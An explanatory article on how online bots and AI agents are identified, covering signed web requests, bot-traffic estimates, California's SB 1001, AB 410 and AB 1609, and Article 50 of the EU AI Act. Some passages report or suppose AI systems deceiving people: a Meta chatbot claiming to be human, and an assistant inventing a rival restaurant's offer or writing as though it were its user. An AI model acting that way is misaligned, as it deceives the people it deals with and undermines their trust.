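# Identifying automated agents online: disclosure laws, signed web requests and know-your-agent schemes

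## Bots, agents and what others need to know about them

A bot is any program that sends requests or messages over the internet without a person making each one. Search engines have long used bots to read and index web pages, and shops use them to watch each other's prices. An agent is a bot that carries out a task for someone and chooses its own steps, today usually with a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. (Some engineers instead treat bots as a type of agent, as *Web bot auth Glossary* (Meunier, 2025) does.) Now that agents browse, write to people and buy things, lawmakers and engineers want them to identify themselves. Lawmakers have written rules requiring that people be told when they are dealing with a machine, and engineers are working on ways for a website to check who sent it a request.

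Nadia wants a table for eight on Saturday and asks an assistant to find one. The assistant reads twenty restaurants' websites, emails one restaurant to ask whether the kitchen can handle a nut allergy, and pays an £80 deposit on its booking page after the restaurant says yes. The assistant is the agent. The company that runs it and holds its cryptographic keys is the operator, and Nadia, the person it acts for, is the principal. The web server that receives the agent's requests is the site, which engineers' drafts call the "origin". One party can be both operator and principal, as when a search engine sends out a crawler for its own index.

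The restaurant might want to know five things about its visitor:

1. Is it a machine?
2. Who operates it?
3. For whom does it act?
4. What may it do?
5. How much may it use?

People tend to lump these questions together as "identity", but answering one leaves the next open. If the email ends with a line saying that an automated assistant wrote it, the restaurant's manager knows she is dealing with a machine but not whose it is, since anyone can rent a language model. If she also learns that the operator is a large, respectable company, she still doesn't know which of its millions of customers is behind the email. It could be Nadia, or a tout who books tables to resell them.

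Even if the manager knows Nadia's name, she still cannot tell what Nadia agreed to. Nadia may have asked only for a list of options, in which case the assistant did not have permission to spend the £80. The restaurant may also set limits, such as accepting bookings from agents but not letting them copy its photographs. Even when both sides agree on what the assistant may do, they still have to settle how often it may do it. An assistant can look for a free table with one request, but if it checks for a cancellation every two seconds, it makes 43,200 requests in a day.

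A person can know whom a sender acts for without knowing whether the sender is a machine. Erin Kissane, a writer who studies the social internet, told Ma and Wong (2026), in *Bots outnumber humans online*, that she suspected an estate lawyer of feeding her family's papers to a chatbot that then started emailing her. She knew whom the sender acted for but had to guess whether it was a machine. A site can also limit how much a bot uses without learning who runs it, if the bot can show that it belongs to an approved group. Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose such a system in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*.

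The main standards effort covers only one item on the list, who operates the bot, and only for operators who choose to identify themselves. It comes from a working group on bots that visit websites at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. The group's charter, *Web Bot Auth*, commits it to methods by which a bot can prove that it belongs to a given company, developer or product. The charter leaves out proving who the end user is, a vocabulary for describing a bot's intent, and techniques for telling people apart from bots that choose not to take part.

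### What a site can see of its visitor

The restaurant's server gets most of its information about a visitor from the request itself. To request a page, a browser or bot sends a few lines of text. The first line names the page, and the lines below it, called headers, add details such as the reader's preferred language. The User-Agent header identifies the program sending the request, but a bot can use any name there, including that of someone else's bot or an ordinary browser. The reason can be harmless. Meunier points out that an agent working through the Chromium browser may keep the browser's name so that pages display properly.

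Every request also comes from an IP address, the number to which the network delivers the reply. A sender cannot usefully fake one, because the reply would go to somebody else. Many operators publish lists of their addresses so that sites can recognise their bots. But the company that owns an address is often not the one using it. Agents commonly run in a cloud provider's data centre, on addresses rented from the provider, and an address may have a bad reputation because of a previous customer.

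Sites have two old tools for managing incoming requests. One is robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site crawlers may and may not read. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) compares its directives to a "keep out" sign, since they can't stop an operator who ignores them. The other is the rate limit, a cap on the number of requests a visitor can make in a given time, after which the server refuses or delays the rest. The server can enforce this limit, but it must first decide which requests come from the same visitor. If it counts by IP address, Nadia's assistant may share one allowance with thousands of the operator's other customers, while a scraper that rents ten thousand addresses gets a separate allowance for each.

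If each bot agreed on a secret password with each site, the site could tell which bot sent a request. Meunier considers this impractical beyond a few partnerships, because the bot would need to share a secret with every site on the web, and a secret becomes harder to keep or replace as more parties hold it.

Public-key signatures don't require a shared secret. The operator's computer generates two linked numbers, a private key that the operator keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. To sign a message, the computer combines it with the private key to produce a short string of characters called the signature. Anyone who has the message, the signature and the public key can check that the matching private key signed exactly that message. If someone changes £80 to £800 in transit, the check fails. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from a well-chosen public key,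 so any number of restaurants can check the assistant's signature without being able to forge it.

Web Bot Auth, the draft protocol that shares the IETF group's name, applies this to web requests. The check shows that the holder of a particular key signed the request. Linking that key to a company takes a further step, and cryptography cannot show whether the company or its customer is honest.

### How much of the traffic is automated

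Site owners put up with unidentified bots for decades. Identifying them became pressing as bot traffic grew and some bots became customers. In June 2026 Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, a company that relays and filters traffic for millions of websites, announced that bots had overtaken people online. He had not expected this before 2027. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Cloudflare attributed 57.5% of requests for web pages to bots.

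Prince called it a first, but Cloudflare's own earlier figures make that hard to accept. According to Belson, bots unconnected with AI made 50% of all requests for web pages at the start of 2025, and humans made 43%. Machines of all kinds therefore made 57%, nearly the same share that Prince announced as a milestone a year and a half later. Machines were also ahead on 2 December 2025, when the human share was 47%. Cloudflare may have changed how it sorts traffic in the meantime. The company has also been inconsistent about the date. Its data for the first quarter of 2026 already came with the claim that machines had outnumbered people for the first time, but *Cloudflare hits 10m developers, up from 7.4m*, in The News International, reports that the company placed the crossover in May.

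Other firms' estimates of automated traffic vary. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) gives a share of 53% for 2025, up from 51% the year before. Thales (2026), the French technology group that owns Imperva, divides the 53% into 40 points of malicious bots and 13 of harmless ones. DataDome, which sells bot detection, found that bots made up about 26.5% of traffic on more than 75,000 customer sites between July 2025 and June 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (2026). In *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*, Benjamin (2026) reports the data firm 51Degrees' figure of 13%, which covers only AI bots and so isn't comparable with the others. Rescorla and Barnes cite a press article for a figure of 35% at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia. They also give a figure of over 50% for Cloudflare, which comes from the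 same review of 2025 that Belson describes.

The firms' figures differ partly because they count different things. Cloudflare's headline share covers only requests for HTML, the file that holds a page's text and structure. When a person opens the restaurant's page, the browser also fetches photographs, fonts and scripts, often dozens of files, whereas many crawlers fetch only the HTML. Bots therefore make up a larger share of HTML requests than of all requests, and Belson warns that the two shares differ.

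Each firm also sees only its own customers' traffic. Even Cloudflare, which has more than 20% of the web behind its network according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, sees only part of the web. The bot share it measures also fluctuates. Thubron, in *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet*, reported a share of around 56%, with a peak of 62% within the previous week.

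Misrecognition is the hardest error to measure. A firm can count only the bots it recognises, and Osmonbekov notes that agents often escape detection when they use an ordinary browser and navigate like a person. Detection systems also misclassify real traffic, and she cites a University of Bamberg study that found "soft block" rates of 7% to 15% from such errors. All these firms sell bot protection or web traffic data, which is a reason to read their press releases with some care, but not to dismiss their measurements. The evidence supports only a rough estimate that bots make between a quarter and three-fifths of requests. This is not their share of visitors, since one crawler can fetch more pages in an hour than a person reads in a year.

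Very little of this traffic comes from assistants like Nadia's. Crawlers that gather text to train AI models still make up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic, according to figures from the security firm HUMAN Security that Osmonbekov also reports. The firm found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms had grown by 7,851% in a year, mostly because there was so little of it to begin with. DataDome counted 58.2 million requests from agents' browsers in September 2026, up from 12.5 million in August, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026). All AI bots together averaged about eight billion requests a month on DataDome's network at the time, so the agents' share was under 1%.

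Agents go to pages where a mistake costs money. The widely used agent most like Nadia's assistant is Muse, a personal agent from Meta that runs a browser on its own machine in the cloud and became fully available on 22 September 2026. In DataDome's sample, 8.9% of Muse's requests reached forms, logins, shopping carts, payment pages or pages for opening an account, and 81% of those went to forms. Nearly all of Muse's requests (99.3%) came from cloud and content-delivery networks. Many sites treat addresses on these networks as a sign of scraping and trust the ones that internet providers give to households. A restaurant with that policy would block Nadia's assistant. Dropping the policy also carries a risk, because an assistant looking up a customer's order can at first resemble a bot trying stolen passwords, and a single request may not be enough to tell them apart.

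Even when every bot behaves, "how much may it use?" is a contentious question because money is involved. Avani Wildani, formerly Cloudflare's head of AI research, described the web to Ma and Wong as a road system that billboards used to pay for. Bots are lorries whose drivers ignore the billboards, so someone has to start charging tolls. Prince favours small automatic payments each time an agent opens a page, according to Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026). Cloudflare already runs a scheme through which sites charge crawlers, so he has a financial interest in the answer.

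### Telling a person, proving to a server

People and servers both need to know about the assistant, but they can use different information. Disclosure means telling a person that she is dealing with a machine, and sometimes whom it acts for. Authentication means that a server checks whether a message comes from the holder of a known identity.

The manager who reads the email about the nut allergy needs a disclosure in a language she understands, early enough to affect her reply. A signature in the headers of a web request doesn't help her, because she never sees those headers and the IETF group deals only with HTTP, the protocol of the web, not with email. The booking page needs something it can verify automatically, in a fraction of a second, for every request. A sentence claiming to come from a reputable assistant doesn't meet that need, because any program can send the same sentence.

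So the restaurant can have authentication without disclosure, or the reverse. Its server may verify the operator's signature on the request that pays the deposit while the manager believes she has been writing to Nadia all week. Or the assistant may disclose in the email that it is automated, then reach the booking page as an anonymous browser from a data centre. The manager has no practical way to check the claims in the email, so disclosure depends on legal duties, such as those in California and the European Union, while authentication depends mostly on keys.

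Meunier's first reason for agents to identify themselves to sites is compliance with transparency rules. A signed request could help an operator meet a duty to inform people only if the site passed the information on to them.

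## California's bot disclosure law and what disclosure costs a seller

California passed the first American law against bots that pose as people to sell things or win votes. Governor Jerry Brown signed the bill, SB 1001, on 28 September 2018, and it became operative on 1 July 2019. The text, published as the California Legislature's *Bots* (2018), bans a particular kind of deception and treats disclosure as a defence. This is narrower than a duty on bots to identify themselves, which is how people often describe the law.

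### What the act forbids

Under section 17941 of the state's Business and Professions Code, a person acts unlawfully only if all of these things are true:

1. The person uses a bot to communicate or interact online with someone in California.
2. The person intends to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity.
3. The purpose is to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication.
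4. The aim of that deception is to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.
5. The person has not disclosed that the bot is a bot.

Under the act, an automated online account counts as a bot if "all or substantially all" of what it does or posts is not the result of a person. The act sets no percentage. An article from ABTL (2019), an association of business trial lawyers, gives the example of a customer service account that asks a few automated questions before an employee takes over. Such an account might not count as a bot, even though software writes many of its messages. The act also has a drafting flaw. It defines "person" to include corporations, so a company could argue that everything its bot posts is the result of a person, namely the company. A court would probably reject that argument, because it would exempt nearly every commercial bot.

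Summaries tend to drop the third condition, which concerns deception about the content of the message. Suppose a shop's bot calls itself Sophie and tells a customer that a coat is waterproof. If the coat is waterproof, the bot has misled the customer only about its identity, and the shop has probably not broken this law. If the coat leaks and the shop knows it, the customer has been deceived about both the bot and the coat. The two kinds of deception can also overlap. If the bot writes that it wore the coat on a hike last weekend, the claim is false because it is a machine, and a prosecutor could call that a deception about content. The act does not define "content", so it is unclear how far this argument would go.

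A disclosure must be "clear, conspicuous, and reasonably designed to inform" the people with whom the bot communicates. The act doesn't specify the wording, placement or timing. A shop that properly discloses that its sales agent is a bot is not liable under section 17941, even if it lets the bot make false claims about a product. It could still be liable for false advertising, because the act's duties are in addition to those in other laws.

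The act applies to a bot that deceives the customers of an online shop with 400 visitors a month just as it does to one on Facebook. Section 17941 covers bots that communicate "online", which the act defines as on any public-facing website or application, whatever its size. Some compliance guides wrongly say that the act covers only platforms with at least 10 million monthly visitors. That figure comes from the act's definition of an "online platform", which is a public website or application with 10 million or more monthly visitors or users from the United States for most months of the past year. Section 17941 doesn't use that term. It appears again only in section 17942(c), which exempts service providers of such platforms, including web hosts, so the threshold only helps to define that exemption.

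Legislative staff have made a similar mistake. *Bots* (2025), an analysis of a later bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives the act's current definition of a bot as an account "on an online platform" that mimics a person's account. If the act used that definition, the guides would be right about the threshold.

### Cases at the edge

An online shop might have a chat window with no name or photograph, run by a bot that answers questions truthfully. Even if some customers assume they are typing to an employee, the shop has not broken California's disclosure law, because it did not intend to mislead them about the bot and did not deceive them about the goods.

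A bot that denies being a machine may still be lawful. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2025) quotes WIRED magazine's tests of Max, a Meta chatbot modelled on the chef Roy Choi. When WIRED asked Max whether he was an AI, Max replied, "I'm the real deal, baby!" Meta displayed the words "AI by Meta" under the bot's picture, and a court would have to decide whether that label was still a clear disclosure after the denial. The court might never reach that question, because Max was chatting about recipes and was not obviously trying to sell anything or win a vote.

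The act is harder to apply to a buyer's agent. It covers a "purchase or sale", so it can apply to buyers. Suppose the restaurant Nadia wants to book is in San Francisco, and her assistant emails the manager to haggle over the deposit. If the assistant truthfully writes that Nadia will book for a deposit of $60, the manager may think she is writing to a human, but she isn't misled about the offer. The assistant would also deceive her about the content if it invented a rival restaurant that charges no deposit.

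The act also requires that someone intended the deception. Nadia may know nothing about the invented rival, and the operator may have instructed its assistant never to lie. The act covers a person who uses a bot to deceive others, but it has no rule for an agent that makes up a lie on its own. It is also unclear whether Nadia or the operator "uses" the assistant. A private email to one manager may not count as appearing on a "public-facing" website or application, though a court could read the definition either way.

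A crawler that copies the restaurant's menu clearly falls outside the act. It usually has no account, sends requests to a server rather than messages to a person, and isn't used to persuade anyone to buy or vote. Its operator can put a false name in the User-Agent header without breaching this act.

### Who could enforce it

The act specifies no enforcer or penalty and gives a deceived customer no express right to sue. The most likely route to court is California's unfair competition law, section 17200 of the same code. It forbids unlawful business practices, so a claimant can rely on a breach of another statute. Public prosecutors can seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private claimants must have lost money or property because of the practice, and can usually get an injunction and their money back.

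This route suits a shopper who bought a leaking coat because of Sophie. It helps a voter much less, because the voter has lost no money and may have trouble showing that a political campaign is a business practice. The act's election provisions are therefore harder to enforce than its sales provisions.

There is little sign that anyone has used the act. The Senate Judiciary Committee's 2025 analysis, written six years after the act became operative, recounts the act's history without mentioning any lawsuit or prosecution under it. This is weak evidence because such an analysis need not list cases, but the bill it describes would have added the enforcement clause that the act lacks. No well-known judgment has settled what "substantially all" means or what counts as deception about content.

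### The free-speech objection

The act is narrow largely because civil liberties groups fought a broader bill. In 2018 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, objected that the original bill covered every bot, regardless of its use or whether it did any harm. EFF also warned that the bill threatened online anonymity and would lead platforms to take down lawful posts by humans. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* explains that some proposals punish platforms for failing to label or remove suspected bots quickly, which gives platforms good reason to remove anything doubtful, including posts by people.

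The legal scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo made the fullest case against bot disclosure laws in *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019). They argue that these laws fit poorly with the goals that states give for them, and think that enforcement could unmask anonymous speakers. Although a bot can say whatever it likes after identifying itself, they think the systems used to identify bots could later help companies and other governments to censor.

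A law meant to identify bots can also lead people to give up their anonymity, even though it doesn't require humans to disclose anything. If an anonymous account criticises a mayor, for example, and the mayor's supporters report it as a bot, its owner may be able to disprove this only by coming forward. Calo described this problem in Stanford CIS's *How Bots Could Hack Your Health*, and noted that people generally have a right to remain anonymous.

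Hertzberg, the senator behind the bill, responded by narrowing it. The enacted version covers only deception aimed at a sale or a vote, and it does not require platforms to police their users. EFF welcomed the result, and the Knight Institute's essay calls it narrowly tailored and a possible template for other states. The change is a good answer to the complaint about breadth, since a bot that writes poems or argues about football has no duty to disclose.

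This only partly answers the complaint about anonymity, because a prosecutor still has to show that an account is automated, and some suspected accounts will belong to people. The risk is greatest with elections because, as Calo observed, messages meant to sway a vote can be hard to distinguish from protected political speech. American courts protect advertising less than political speech. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the Houston Law Review, recommends expanding the commercial part of the law so that the law no longer appears to single out political content.

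### AB 410 and the laws that passed instead

In February 2025 Assemblymember Lori Wilson introduced AB 410, which would have added a general duty to disclose bots. CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025) records how the bill changed. Wilson's first version deleted the existing law's conditions about intent, deception, sales and votes, so anyone who used a bot to communicate online with a person in California would have had to disclose it. In March she restored the old offence and added a separate duty for a bot to disclose that it was a bot before any interaction.

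The final version, from April 2025, would have required the person using a bot to disclose it when the bot first communicated with someone. The bot would also have had to answer truthfully if asked whether it was human, and not mislead people about it. These duties would have applied regardless of any intent to deceive, and not only to sales or elections. Max's answer to WIRED would have violated them. Public prosecutors could have sought an injunction or $1,000 per violation.

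The April version was also narrower because it covered only accounts or applications that a reasonable person could take for human and that ran substantially on generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound. It was further limited to bots that communicate autonomously, which would exempt bots with some form of human oversight, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. Nadia would not have had to disclose her assistant if she read and approved every email before the assistant sent it. If she let the assistant write on its own, she would have had to tell the manager from the first email, provided that the email counted as "online".

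EFF wrote again to object that a disclosure rule for all chatbots, not just deceptive ones, served no significant interest and violated the First Amendment. The Assembly committee replied that nobody decides in advance what a language model will write, so its output has a weaker link to human speech than the prewritten answers of an older chatbot. The committee drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which suggested that technology can weaken the connection between a system's output and a human speaker's rights. Its other main reply was that courts routinely uphold disclosure rules and review them less strictly than rules that restrict speech.

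The second reply is more persuasive. AB 410 would have compelled a statement from people who use bots, and those people have speech rights even if their software has none. The committee conceded that someone might tune a bot so closely to their own message that the rule would affect their rights. But the required statement is short and factual, and the bot could still discuss any subject.

The Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 to 2 in June 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee backed it by 13 to 0 in July. Microsoft supported it. But on 29 August 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill under submission, meaning it did not pass the bill on. Staff had warned that the new penalty could bring "unknown, potentially significant costs" to the courts. The bill carried over into 2026, according to CCIA, a technology trade association, but did not advance. It died when the legislature's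 two-year session ended on 31 August 2026, leaving the 2018 act unamended.

California also regulates bots by type. SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which simulate a relationship with their users. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. They must also give users they know to be minors a reminder every three hours, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. Unlike SB 1001, SB 243 gives injured users an express right to sue, for at least $1,000 per violation, as Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025) explains.

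AB 1609, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 28 September 2026, sets rules for customer service from 1 January 2027. It covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationwide, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026). These businesses may not represent a customer service chatbot as human, and they must clearly disclose the chatbot if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. SB 1050 requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, also from 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026).

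Fox Rothschild's *California AB 1609 Requires Large Businesses To Disclose AI Customer Service Bots* (2026) names Maine and Utah as other states with disclosure rules. Maine's law requires a clear notice when a chatbot used in trade could lead a reasonable consumer to believe it is human. In Utah, a business generally has to disclose a bot only if the consumer asks, but the rules are stricter for some licensed occupations.

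Like Article 50 of the EU AI Act, these newer laws don't require SB 1001's double deception. A large shop will have to label Sophie as a bot even if everything Sophie writes about the coat is true. But AB 1609 and the laws in Maine and Utah protect consumers from businesses' bots, so they don't help the restaurant manager, whose business receives messages from a consumer's bot.

### What happens when a bot discloses

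A disclosure law hurts the sellers who must obey it if customers treat a bot worse when they know it isn't human. Researchers have tested whether customers do this by having the same bot identify itself to some people and not to others.

In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), the best-known field experiment on bot disclosure, Luo, Tong, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a structured sales call from either a chatbot or a human. Bots that did not disclose they were bots sold as much as proficient salespeople and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the bot disclosed this at the start of the call, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7%, so a seller would need about five such calls to match the sales from one undisclosed call. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, though its script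 and abilities were the same.

The drop was smaller when the bot disclosed later in the exchange, so the timing rule in AB 410 matters more than it might seem to. SB 1001 sets no time for disclosure, so a seller might wait until after the pitch to mention the bot, although a notice given once the customer has decided is hardly "reasonably designed to inform". The drop was also smaller among customers who had used AI before. Far more people have done so now than in 2019, so the 80% figure is a poor guide to what a shop would lose today.

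Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon, Soroye and colleagues found that disclosure also makes bots less effective outside sales, in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019). Almost 700 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Each played with a human or a bot, and the researchers told some the truth about their partner and lied to others, to separate the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of the label. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but only when people believed the bot was human. Participants who knew they were playing with a bot stayed biased against it, even after many rounds in which it cooperated.

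Those bots were built before language models became common, but newer work with ChatGPT found similar results. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), Dvorak, Stumpf, Fehrler and colleagues had 3,552 people play two-player games about fairness, trust, cooperation and coordination. In some games ChatGPT made one player's decisions, but that player's winnings still depended on the result, much as Nadia's money is at stake when her assistant negotiates. When the other players knew that ChatGPT was deciding, they became less fair, trusting and cooperative, even though a human would bear the consequences.

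They did not react this way when they were unsure whether they faced a person or a machine. A vague notice, such as "some of our messages may be automated", could therefore cost a seller much less than a plain one. The participants who could delegate handed decisions to ChatGPT more often when the other player would not find out.

Disclosure does not always reduce a bot's influence. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that an AI wrote the text, told others that a human expert wrote it, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far opinions moved.

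The results may differ because a reader can judge a written argument without caring who wrote it, while a customer on the phone has to decide whether to keep talking and whether to trust the caller. None of these studies tests that explanation directly. The finding on political messages also lends some support to Lamo and Calo's point about poor fit. If labels leave those messages as persuasive as before, a law that allows a campaign's bot as long as it discloses what it is will protect voters less than its drafters hoped.

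Disclosure also hurts people who use AI for their own work. In thirteen experiments reported in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), people and organisations that disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than those that did not. This happened whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so a legal duty to disclose does not prevent the loss of trust. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI.

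Survey results are consistent with the experiments on sales. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) cites a company's poll of 594 consumers, 81% of whom said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. However, people do not always do what they tell pollsters, and the poll offered them a human alternative that many shops do not provide.

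### Why a seller would stay silent

Suppose that a bot that doesn't disclose it is a bot makes 20 sales in 100 conversations, each at a profit of $50, and so earns $1,000. If disclosure cuts sales by 80%, as in Luo and colleagues' experiment, the bot earns $200, and disclosure costs the seller $8 per conversation. A penalty of $1,000 for each undisclosed conversation, as in AB 410, would make nondisclosure less profitable than disclosure only if prosecutors punished more than one conversation in 125. With AB 1609's top penalty of $10,000, the threshold would be one in 1,250. If disclosure cuts sales by only 10%, it costs the seller $1 per conversation, and even rare punishment would make nondisclosure less profitable.

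A seller that is outside AB 1609 and tells the truth about its goods often faces no penalty under Californian law for not disclosing its bots, because SB 1001 does not apply without deception about content. If the seller does disclose, it loses money and gains no legal benefit. It also loses customers to competitors that don't disclose, which is the best argument for a general duty like the one in AB 410. If every shop has to label its bots, a customer who dislikes bots cannot switch to a shop that hides them, although she can still decide not to buy.

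A general duty to disclose helps only if someone can tell when a seller has broken it. The Assembly committee accepted that bad actors would probably not disclose, but hoped that honest disclosures would teach consumers how common bots are and make them more careful. Disclosure could also make consumers less careful. Once they are used to seeing labels on bots, they may assume a human wrote an unlabelled message, which would make bots that don't disclose more convincing than before.

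Buyers have the same incentive on a smaller scale. If the manager would give Nadia a better price than she would give a machine, Nadia gains by having her assistant write as though it were her. If the manager found out, she would trust Nadia somewhat less, as in Schilke and Reimann's experiments, but she is unlikely to find out because she has only the text of an email to go on.

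## What the EU AI Act requires an AI agent to disclose

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, makes the company behind an AI system, rather than the person using it, responsible for letting people know that they are dealing with AI. The binding text, on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires providers to design systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" (human beings, as opposed to companies) so that those people know "they are interacting with an AI system". Under Article 50(5), they must get this information in a clear and distinguishable form, no later than the first interaction.

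Unlike California's SB 1001, the article applies even if nobody intends to deceive. But it doesn't mention agents or the people they act for. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, addressed both on 20 July 2026 in its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*. Under paragraph 31, an agent must disclose whom it acts for as well as what it is. The guidelines aren't binding, so it matters whether the article itself supports the duty to disclose whom the agent acts for.

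### Who must make the agent disclose

The full text of the European Commission's guidelines, *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it into service under their own name. For an assistant like Nadia's, the provider is normally the operator.

Suppose the restaurant is in Lisbon. An American operator would still have to comply, because the act covers foreign providers if people use their systems' output in the EU. A provider gets some leniency if it doesn't offer its system in the EU and couldn't have foreseen its use there, but that would be hard to argue for an assistant that books restaurants anywhere in the world.

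Article 50(1) puts no duty on a business that uses somebody else's agent (a "deployer" in the act's terms), nor on Nadia, since she uses her assistant privately. The provider therefore has to build an assistant that tells people it is an AI, whoever is using it. An operator that let Nadia switch the disclosure off would probably be in breach.

Developers of open-source agents have the same duty as other providers, but anyone who downloads the code can delete the instruction to disclose. A business that did this and ran the altered agent under its own name would probably become a provider itself, while a private person who did it for her own use probably would not.

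### The four tests

Article 50(1) applies only to a system that passes four tests, which the European Commission sets out in paragraph 30:

1. It is an AI system. Ordinary out-of-office replies and quick answers that follow fixed rules don't count.
2. It is intended to interact. Information or actions must be able to pass both ways, as in a conversation, so a spam filter fails this test. One message and one reply are enough, and either side can start.
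3. The interaction is direct. The system itself communicates with the person, rather than helping an employee who does.
4. The other party is a natural person, whether she is a consumer or at work.

Under the guidelines, a company can't escape the third test by putting an employee nominally in charge of its bot. The AI's replies need a disclosure unless a human properly reviews them and sends them as the main correspondent. The manager is dealing with Nadia if she reads each email, changes what she likes and sends it herself, but with an AI if the assistant sends the emails and Nadia could look at them if she wanted. Thibau Duquin and Frederiek Fernhout, lawyers at Stibbe, add in Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* that merely copying and pasting the AI's suggestions doesn't count as reviewing them. California's failed AB 410 would have been more lenient on this point.

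The fourth test excludes "backend machine-to-machine calls" between AI systems, including agents, when the output isn't meant to reach a person. This follows from the article's purpose, which is to help people decide how far to trust what they read and hear. The European Commission's Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, also excludes systems that work only in the background from the duty.

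The exclusion doesn't apply if a human is at the end of the chain. Suppose Nadia's assistant sends its question to the restaurant's agent, which then writes to the manager. Duquin and Fernhout read the guidelines as covering both agents, although only the restaurant's agent communicates with the manager.

### Obvious cases and police work

A provider doesn't have to disclose an AI that would be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The European Commission interprets this phrase in line with the "average consumer" of EU consumer law. The provider must work out who is likely to come across the system, including people outside its target audience, and what an average member of that group would notice. If the group includes children or elderly people, the provider must expect them to notice less.

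The Commission wants this exception to apply only when there is "almost no doubt left". General awareness that chatbots exist isn't enough. A coding assistant open only to professional developers qualifies, as does a computer-controlled character in a single-player game. A helpdesk chatbot does not qualify if customers might think an employee is writing its replies.

An email from an agent is even less likely to qualify, because it has no robotic voice or visible machinery to show that the sender is artificial. ICTRecht's *Transparency for AI agents* concludes that agents that book hotels by email must disclose that they are artificial.

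The other exception is for systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. An AI agent used undercover can therefore pose as a human. Public authorities other than the police can also rely on this exception if the law authorises them to use the system. The exception doesn't cover chatbots that the public uses to report crimes. If an authority uses one system for both investigations and routine enquiries, it must still tell people who make routine enquiries that they are dealing with an AI.

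### What paragraph 31 adds for agents

Paragraph 31 covers agents "capable of interacting" with the person who instructs them, or with anyone else while they carry out a task. The European Commission's examples of such tasks are making bookings, handling correspondence, negotiating or concluding contracts, and buying things. Providers must design these agents to disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". The Commission wants people to know where a message comes from, who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for what it does.

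Often a provider can't tell in advance whether its agent will deal with a human. Nadia's assistant may reach an automated booking system at one restaurant and a manager at the next. In such cases, the provider must build disclosure into the agent's architecture and instruct it to disclose itself "as such" wherever it is "reasonably likely" to interact with a natural person. This includes people who represent a company, such as the restaurant manager.

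"As such" presumably means "as an AI agent". The Commission doesn't repeat the duty to name the principal at this point, so it is unclear whether an agent that isn't sure of its audience must give Nadia's name without being asked.

The agent also has to tell Nadia that it is an AI. It should do so at every new interaction and at key steps, such as when it asks for her authorisation or reports back. Key steps also include those where it relies on another AI's output, such as an answer about the nut allergy from the restaurant's chatbot.

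Much of this was new in July. The European Commission's *Consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations under the AI Act* (2026) ran from 8 May to 3 June. The *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* covered agents "designed to interact" with people, not all those capable of it, and didn't mention the principal. They required an agent to disclose itself where contact with a person was "likely", which is probably much the same as "reasonably likely", but didn't mention the agent's architecture. They only encouraged providers to make their systems disclose their nature when asked, whereas the final version requires this. The final version also added the explicit exclusion for machine-to-machine calls.

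Respondents to the consultation may have suggested the duty to name the principal, but the draft didn't include it, so companies and privacy groups had no proposed wording to criticise.

### Whether the article supports naming the principal

The wording of Article 50(1) doesn't support a duty to name the principal. The manager can know that she is "interacting with an AI system" without knowing that it acts for Nadia. Conventus Law notes that the act never uses the word "agent", and that the Commission considered adding agents to it through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, but decided against it. The Commission's paragraph on what a notification must contain requires only a statement that the other party is artificial and not human.

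The best argument for a duty to disclose whom an agent acts for is the purpose of Article 50, because European courts read laws in the light of their purpose. The Commission lists impersonation, deception and fraud among the risks that the article should reduce. If an agent emails a manager to make a booking and discloses only that it is an AI, the manager doesn't know whom to hold to the booking.

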